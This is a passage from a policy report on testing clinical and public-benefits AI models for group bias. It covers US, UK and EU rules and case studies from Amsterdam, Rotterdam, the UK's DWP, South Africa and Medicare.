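The stopping rule for a biased model should state what will replace it and how well the replacement works for each group. Avishkar Sharma, director of AI at Jefferson Health, compares a biased model to a contaminated batch of anaesthetic, which a hospital would withdraw at once (Southwick, 2026, *AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled*). The comparison works if a safe substitute is available. But if a model finds 85% of cases in one group and 75% in another, and nurses without it find 60% in both, withdrawing it makes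 both groups worse off.

Someone with the authority to refuse approval then signs the decision. The record should include the test results, the departments and patients for which the hospital approves the model, the safeguards for any group with inconclusive results, and the date of the next test. It helps to have both a senior clinician and the analyst who ran the tests sign, because the clinician knows the harm a missed case can do and the analyst knows how uncertain the results are.

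### Why fairness may not carry over to another hospital

A supplier may have already narrowed the performance gaps between patient groups and may offer the results as proof that its model is fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with methods designed to reduce such gaps. The methods worked on new images from the same source, but the models with the smallest gaps there were often not the fairest on images from other hospitals.

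Differences in testing can bring back a gap between groups that a developer has already corrected. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it misses equally few cases in two groups at a hospital where everyone gets a full set of blood tests. At a second hospital, patients in one group mostly come to a walk-in clinic that orders fewer tests. The missing inputs lower their scores, so the model misses more of their cases even though it has not changed.

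Newer work supports the finding. In tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, the typical racial gap in false positive rates was twice as large at the Boston hospital as at Stanford. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had suggested choosing models that encode less demographic information about patients, since these tended to stay fairer at other sites, but Gupta and colleagues found that how strongly a model encoded race did not predict its gaps. The Gupta study compared versions of a single model at fewer sites, so it does not refute the earlier result, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on how much demographic information a model encodes instead of testing it locally.

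Models sometimes remain accurate in a new setting. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters in a community health system's emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.906 to 0.960. Those figures are for all patients together, not for each patient group separately.

Wong and colleagues compared how the second version of Epic's sepsis model performed by age, sex, race and ethnicity at all four health systems. They found that performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures. Each system had trained the model on its own patients, so this is evidence about local training more than about how a model performs somewhere it wasn't trained. Some groups were also too small to rule out a serious gap in performance. MetroHealth, for example, had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis and 7 in the category "other".

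### What the FDA reviews and what escapes

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence about a device, not a hospital's use of it. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, keep the two sets separate, and report results for subgroups. These recommendations are not binding, and the public summaries of cleared devices often omit these details.

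Many tools never reach the FDA. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information about patients.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

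None of these four conditions concerns bias, so a tool can meet them all even if nobody has tested it on any subgroup. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the law. It had expected exempt software to offer several options, but now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

An X-ray reader falls under FDA review because of the first condition. The status of sepsis alerts is less clear in practice. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that warns staff of sepsis as a device, since staff have little time to check the basis for a warning. But Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Once the federal disclosure rule lapses, a hospital buying a tool outside FDA review will depend on its contract for information about the training data.

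### Section 1557 and the end of disparate impact under Title VI

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers most hospitals. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, the rule that the US health department issued in 2024, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". It has three parts:

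1. A hospital must not discriminate through the use of such a tool.
2. It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

The second duty depends on a tool's inputs rather than its results. A tool that predicts cost in place of illness could disadvantage Black patients without using race, age or sex as an input. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to identify the tool. Many clinical models, including Epic's second version, use age. The third duty then applies, and its wording covers the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, not only discrimination by age.

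According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule's definition also leaves out some tools used outside clinical care, including those for scheduling, staffing and billing codes. It probably wouldn't cover the models that led clinics to double-book patients at high risk of missing appointments.

The rule does not prescribe a test. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists possible steps, such as reading published studies, asking vendors about inputs, checking before launch whether a tool's output changes with a patient's race or sex, and auditing the tool in use. The office would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the hospital had customised the tool, which matters to anyone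 who trains a model on local records.

The duties to identify and mitigate took effect on May 1, 2025, and are still law, although shortly before that date Radiology Business' *Enforcement of rule regulating discrimination in AI use will start May 1* reported doubts about whether the new administration would enforce them. A court struck down the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the section on decision support tools is not among the provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and the notice confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

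The larger change came in July 2026 and concerns a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding. HHS's Title VI rules had also covered disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others without any intent to do so. HHS removed that part with immediate effect, arguing that it went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance results by race to avoid trouble. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that HHS did not invite public comment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so LeadingAge concludes that they now have effectively no recourse for it under that law.

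Biased AI systems usually cause this kind of unintended harm. The advocacy group NHeLP said the Justice Department's parallel rule "creates a profound enforcement gap". HHS says it will still weigh statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that measured a large racial gap and kept using the system without a reason would be in a weaker position than one that acted on the gap.

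The change did not amend the Section 1557 rule, and its effect on that rule is disputed. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 adopted the disparate-impact model, and CHLPI (2025) notes that plaintiffs have brought disparate-impact claims under it. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital can argue that claims about race require proof of intent. Until the courts settle this, a hospital should not assume that an unintended racial gap is lawful. It must still make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk from any tool that uses one of the listed inputs.

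### Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. They ask hospitals to set up a governance structure, find out from suppliers how they tested for bias and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own, monitor tools after launch, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but it is useful for persuading a hospital's managers to pay for a silent trial, because they already prepare for the Joint Commission's inspections.

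### The EU AI Act

The AI Act generally treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. A hospital that deploys the system has a narrower duty to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

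Checking for bias often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. The AI Act lets providers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. Amendments agreed in 2026 extend this permission to deployers, so a hospital can use it for its own tests.

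The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026.

Manufacturers have asked for more time partly because they lack agreed ways to comply. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 studies and found that the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law was among the most common complaints. There were also no harmonised standards for AI medical devices, including standards for data quality and bias. A European hospital buying a device before 2028 can still write the requirements of Article 10 of the AI Act into the contract.

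### Who should do the testing

The main arguments for central testing are cost and skill. If 700 hospitals use one model, repeating the same analysis at each is wasteful, and many could not do it well. A regulator can demand data that a supplier would refuse to show a customer, and can keep a bad product off the market. Developers have the training data and can fix the problems they find. Supporters of shared laboratories, which the Coalition for Health AI has promoted, argue that these laboratories could combine records from many hospitals and test products independently.

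The sepsis model is the best argument for local testing. Its developer reported test results that Michigan could not reproduce. Each hospital that trains the second version ends up with a different model, so no laboratory can test the finished product in advance. A laboratory's data may also come mostly from large teaching hospitals, which would leave rural patients as poorly represented as before. No outside tester can find out how a particular hospital's nurses respond to an alert.

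But many hospitals do not test their models. In a national survey published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, told Southwick's publication that year that even larger healthcare providers lacked a good structure for overseeing AI.

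Small hospitals have too few cases to test reliably for bias on their own, even with more money. The trial at Mass General Brigham included two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about 50 each. With 50 cases, a hospital can measure a sensitivity of 82% to within about 11 percentage points either way. If a tenth of those cases come from a minority group, the hospital has only five, which is too few for a useful estimate for that group. Twenty such hospitals testing together would have about 1,000 cases, including 100 from the minority group.

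Testing is therefore best divided by who can do each part. Developers should test subgroups at several sites and share the results, because they have the most data. Regulators or shared laboratories should check those results where the product is the same everywhere. Each hospital should do the tests that depend on its own patients and staff. Even a small hospital can do some of this. It can compare populations in a spreadsheet, run the model silently for a few months to check the data feed and estimate the number of alerts, and have clinicians review 100 records, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. To assess differences between groups, it needs results from a larger hospital with similar patients or from a joint test.

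Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, likewise proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems and a checklist for auditing tools before purchase. A hospital that cannot manage even the reduced version can wait until a similar hospital has published its results, or limit the model to uses where a wrong score does little harm.

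## What to test before use in public benefits

A benefits agency can run most of the same tests as a hospital, but it rarely knows which claimants broke the rules and often lacks records of their ethnicity. A wrong flag can leave someone without money for rent and food. Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on testing a fraud model for bias and still abandoned the model after a few months of live use.

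### How benefits differ from medicine

An agency finds out whether a claim is correct only by investigating it, so its training labels depend on whom earlier staff chose to investigate. Even an investigation may not give a clear answer, because someone has to judge whether a gift from a relative or a late form breaks the rules. In Rotterdam, the label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

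When a benefits model raises a false alarm, the investigation itself does harm, whereas a false alarm in medical screening usually leads to another test. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Imane, a mother of three in Rotterdam who lost her benefits for a month after fraud investigators questioned her in 2019. She borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to take a job. Investigators questioned her again two years later, after the city's model had ranked her as high risk.

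Most claimants are honest, so even a good model flags many honest people. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 180 fraudulent claims and 970 honest ones, so 84% of the claims it flags are honest. Testers may have too few fraudulent claims to measure what share the model catches, but honest claimants are plentiful, and 1,000 from a group are enough to measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.

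The tester still has to know who belongs to the group. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asks claimants optional equality questions, but too few of the people flagged by its model had answered them for the data to be usable. Agencies often have nationality and language on file, but neither is the same as ethnicity. If the agency asks claimants directly, someone outside the fraud team should do it, because people under suspicion have good reason not to answer.

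### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, since an agency that has no legal power to profile claimants needs no pilot.

| Check | What the agency does | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Identifies the law that allows it to profile claimants and to use each input | It has no clear power, or an input amounts to unlawful discrimination |
| Data and labels | Finds out how staff chose each past case and what they meant by its label | The labels mainly show whom staff chose to investigate |
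| Comparison | Investigates random claims, claims that caseworkers pick and claims that the model picks | The model does no better than the caseworkers |
| Errors by group | Compares how often the model wrongly flags honest people in each group | A gap exceeds the limit set in advance |
| Limited pilot | Uses the model on a capped number of live claims | Errors or gaps are larger than in earlier tests |
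| Appeal | Tells people why it selected them and names someone who can reverse the decision | People lose income before anyone can correct a mistake |

The legal check covers individual inputs as well as the system as a whole. For example, Rotterdam's system used language as an input, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk because of their language.

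During the comparison, the investigators should not know whether each claim was picked at random, by caseworkers or by the model. Suppose they find serious errors in 15 of 500 random claims, 100 of 500 that caseworkers picked and 105 of 500 that the model picked. The model found seven times as many claims with serious errors as random selection did, but only five more than the caseworkers it would replace. An agency that reports only the comparison with random selection leaves out the more useful comparison with caseworkers.

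A pilot does less damage if payments continue while staff check a flagged claim. Before the pilot begins, the agency should run the model on real claims without acting on its output, as a hospital would, and write down what would lead it to stop the pilot.

Appeals work only if people know that a model selected them, and auditors in Rotterdam found that residents could not tell whether this had happened to them. The agency should also accept appeals by phone, by post and in person, and count how many succeed in each group. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the people with the least money, time or command of the language are the least likely to appeal.

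### Amsterdam's Smart Check: the data and the first model

When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people for investigation and find a higher share of real errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

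The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model produced a risk score, and any application scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in several European countries, asked the city for the code and data and got most of them at once. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. This worked, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

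The training data had two faults that the journalists could identify from the documents. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

Whether the first model was biased depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
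|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden both groups equally.

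Two groups can score equally on this measure even if honest people in one group are more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on the second measure to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The two measures should be much closer in ordinary use, because very few applicants are worth investigating. The high shares in the table suggest that these data came from past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

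The city next ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to do so for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one, and 14% more likely for men than for women.

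The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, the opposite of the model's pattern. Overall, the model was more biased than the caseworkers.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to correct the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labeled investigation-worthy. The developers count each investigation-worthy Western applicant as 1.25 people and each investigation-worthy non-Western applicant as 0.83. They swap the weights for the other applicants, counting each Western one as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 investigation-worthy people and 50 others, so nationality no longer helps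 predict the label.

Amsterdam's correction to the data is sensible if past investigators were too hard on non-Western applicants, but it makes the data less accurate if the difference between them and other applicants was real. The city had no independent measure to show which was true.

On the past applications, the method made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew on the last measure in the table. The model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, which the city had not looked for, and reweighting by nationality made this worse.

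Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of such effects. He argued that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, and that correcting for that could leave it unfair to those in certain postcodes. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to stop. It argued that a model affecting everyone's rights was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier comments had persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs.

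### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

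The bias had changed direction:

| Whom they wrongly flagged more often | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Not corrected |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people for investigation than before, and the share of investigations that found something barely changed.

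Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, a problem one would expect with a model trained on data where half the cases were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. For example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 5.

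It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with. An agency planning a pilot should have caseworkers also screen at least a random sample of the applications the model screens.

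The team wanted about 12 more months for testing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

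Stopping did not make the process fair. The city went back to caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured, and repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Still, the model was no more accurate than the caseworkers, so it offered little benefit to justify the risk of new errors. If the city had tested the model only against past records, it would have approved it.

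### What access to Rotterdam's training data revealed

Rotterdam used a fraud model from 2017 to 2021 without running the tests that Amsterdam ran. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, and the city trained it on 12,707 past investigations. It ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated around 1,000 of the people ranked highest. The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had run it.

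Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. Rotterdam agreed to release the model and its code but refused to release the training data, sending charts of each variable instead. The city had accidentally included the individual records, without names or addresses, in the code behind the charts.

| What the journalists had | What they could find out |
|---|---|
| The list of inputs | The model used gender and about 20 measures of language |
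| The model itself | How the score changes when one trait changes |
| The training records | How many people of each kind the model had learned from |
| Internal reports | Overall accuracy, and how often random checks found violations |
| No labels for individual people | Nothing about error rates by group |

The records contained only 52 people under 27 (0.4%), although this age group made up almost 7% of recipients. A representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Young people's scores were therefore based on very few examples of people their age, which nobody could have learned from the model's outputs.

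Because they had real records, the journalists could also run paired tests on realistic people. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above the threshold as a single Dutch man.

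These tests show what raised the scores, but not whether the scores were wrong, because the city withheld the labels. Even if the city had supplied them, the labels would have needed checking, because they partly reflected how it had selected people to investigate. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% of those investigated at random. Some of the others were selected through anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, such as checks on all the young men in one neighbourhood.

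Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. The list of inputs supports their argument, because a reviewer needs no data to question a model that uses gender, language and appearance to predict fraud. But to find the shortage of young people in the records, a reviewer would have needed the records or a count of them.

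Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after its Court of Audit had criticised it, and was selecting people at random in 2023.

### The UK's Universal Credit models

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, can request an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and Computer Weekly reported the findings in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

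DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives a fuller analysis, covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compared how often the model referred people in each group to staff, and how often staff then refused them the advance. It counted a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral, among those referred |
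|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to get a referral as those aged 35–44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

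DWP treats the result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By that test, the model did badly for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals. The department promised to retrain it, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept it running.

The figures for couples show that the test is too lenient. DWP counted them as a good result because both were below 1. But if 40% of referrals of single claimants are correct, then fewer than 10% of referrals of couples are correct, and the model wrongly refers couples about 25% more often than single claimants.

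The result for non-UK nationals is more ambiguous. A referral was about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals. But because the model referred them 2.27 times as often, it also wrongly referred them at least 2.27 times as often, which would have been a serious bias by Amsterdam's measure.

Both interpretations assume that staff made the right decisions. If staff wrongly refuse an honest person, the analysis counts the referral as correct. DWP does not tell staff that a referral came from the model, and it mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk, so staff have less reason to defer to the model. Staff could still be stricter with some nationalities. To check for this, DWP could have a second team re-examine a random sample of refusals.

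The harm to people whose advances staff approve appears small, with a median delay of one day. The model's direct savings are also small. DWP told MPs that they came to less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that the model identified and staff rejected. The department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP also reports that the model finds fraud about three times as often as a random control sample, and that the department's wider controls have prevented far more fraud indirectly.

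DWP is now testing a model on a different task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model helps select existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff make all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and the rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates but said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the November report, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not formally a fraud investigation.

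In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts describes the effect of repeated reviews. Such reviews can do this kind of harm whether a person or a model selects the claimant. A limited test is the best time to measure how often each group faces a review that finds nothing, because the department can still withdraw the model easily.

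### Automated refusals in South Africa and prior authorisation in Medicare

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Applicants must use an online system, and the agency automatically checks their bank accounts and government databases. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. Other rules for the grant changed in the same period, so the fall does not measure how many people the checks wrongly refused.

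The main fault was that the system used bank deposits as a proxy for income, so it could count a loan or money that someone was holding for a relative. This kind of error can occur without training data, and a reviewer could find it by interviewing a few hundred refused applicants. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for August 25, 2026.

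Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more.

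Because of that incentive, a company's own past refusals are a poor standard for testing, so independent clinicians should review a random sample of refusals and approvals without seeing the company's decisions. Medicare has race data for most patients, though the data are less reliable for some groups, so it can compare wrongful refusals by race, age and sex. It should also compare how long patients wait, because delayed approvals can also harm them.

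### What US and UK rules require

The White House budget office (OMB) set the rules for federal agencies in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These normally include decisions about access to important government benefits.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and offer people a way to appeal. An agency without access to the model or its data must test the system another way, such as by sending queries and examining the outputs. The memorandum does not require agencies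 to compare error rates between groups, so an agency could comply with a test that reports only overall accuracy.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots can also be exempt. If an agency argues that a system falls outside the rules because a staff member makes the final decision, a reviewer should ask how often staff overrule the system.

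The memorandum binds federal agencies, but it does not directly cover the models that states buy for Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance, which they run largely or partly with federal money. Some of the worst failures have happened in these state-run programmes. Michigan, for example, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. State law, civil-rights law and the terms of federal funding still apply, but someone checking a state system cannot assume that anyone has done the federal tests.

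In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details of its training data confidential, and the court held that this did not excuse the police. A benefits agency that buys a model should expect courts to apply the same reasoning.

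In its analysis, DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic. But the Act defines race to include nationality, so the department should not treat the gap for non-UK nationals as outside its duty.

UK government policy also requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public. DWP's record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model's purpose and type but withholds some details under freedom of information exemptions. From December 2027, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will cover models that decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

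### Secrecy and targeting

Agencies keep fraud models secret because a fraudster who knows the inputs can adjust a claim to avoid being flagged. This is a fair reason to withhold an exact threshold or a rule for spotting fake identities, but not error rates by group, which would not help anyone cheat. Amsterdam published its model's inputs, and the pilot failed for reasons other than cheating.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* objects that DWP went to court to keep details of the risks secret. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, argues that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because it lacks the data to check for bias by race or gender. To solve that second problem, DWP would have to collect the missing data, at least from a sample, rather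 than just publish more documents.

Confidential review by an outsider is a possible compromise. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the advances model and visited DWP. The IMA reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality was not an input, and it closed its inquiry. But nationality was not an input to Amsterdam's model either. The IMA was also satisfied with DWP's other safeguards, but nobody outside can judge its reasons. A reviewer with the same access could recalculate each group's error rates and publish them while keeping the inputs secret.

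DWP defends targeting by arguing that it cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding full evidence from everyone would delay every payment, including those to honest people. The strength of this argument depends on how much better the model is than random selection. Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50% better. Random checks found violations in 21% of cases, so 1,000 investigations would uncover about 210 violations if cases were chosen at random and about 315 if they were chosen with the model. The city would have to decide whether 105 more violations, some of them honest mistakes, justified investigating young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch more often than others.

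Random selection spreads the burden evenly and produces unbiased labels, but it catches fewer organised frauds. An agency can check most claims at random and use a narrow rule for specific signs of fraud, such as many claims paid into one bank account. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased, but a person it wrongly flagged would get a letter offering help instead of a visit from an investigator.

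## What testing can show when the training data are undisclosed

Journalists saw Rotterdam's training records only because the city released them by accident. Most people who check an AI system never see such records and have to work from its outputs. Outputs can establish whether the system treats groups differently on the cases tested. They reveal much less about rare cases or the causes of any difference in treatment. Overlap between the test and training data can also make a biased system look fair.

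### What a measured gap proves

A performance gap measured on a large, representative sample is real whatever the training data contained. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 500 men and 500 women with a confirmed disease, and the model finds it in 90% of the men and 75% of the women. The true gap for patients like these is very probably between 10 and 20 points, and the supplier cannot refute this by showing that half of its training examples were women. If the hospital instead measures a gap of one point with a narrow confidence interval, it has good evidence that the model finds the disease about equally often in men and women, even if the supplier disclosed nothing.

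An auditor who has to give a verdict may need many more cases. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor checks cases one by one and stops as soon as the evidence shows that the gap is above or below an agreed limit. When the true gap was close to the limit, the auditor often ran out of cases before reaching a verdict. Comparing sensitivity took more cases than comparing flagged shares. The verdict applies only to the pool of cases in the audit, so a hospital with different patients cannot rely on it.

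Each query to a language model costs money, so *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses a second model as a stand-in for the audited one to reduce the number of queries. It estimates a gap and states the uncertainty, rather than searching for failures. The method works best when the stand-in resembles the audited model. This resemblance is hard to judge from outside, but changing the stand-in made little difference in the researchers' own check.

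### Rare combinations of traits

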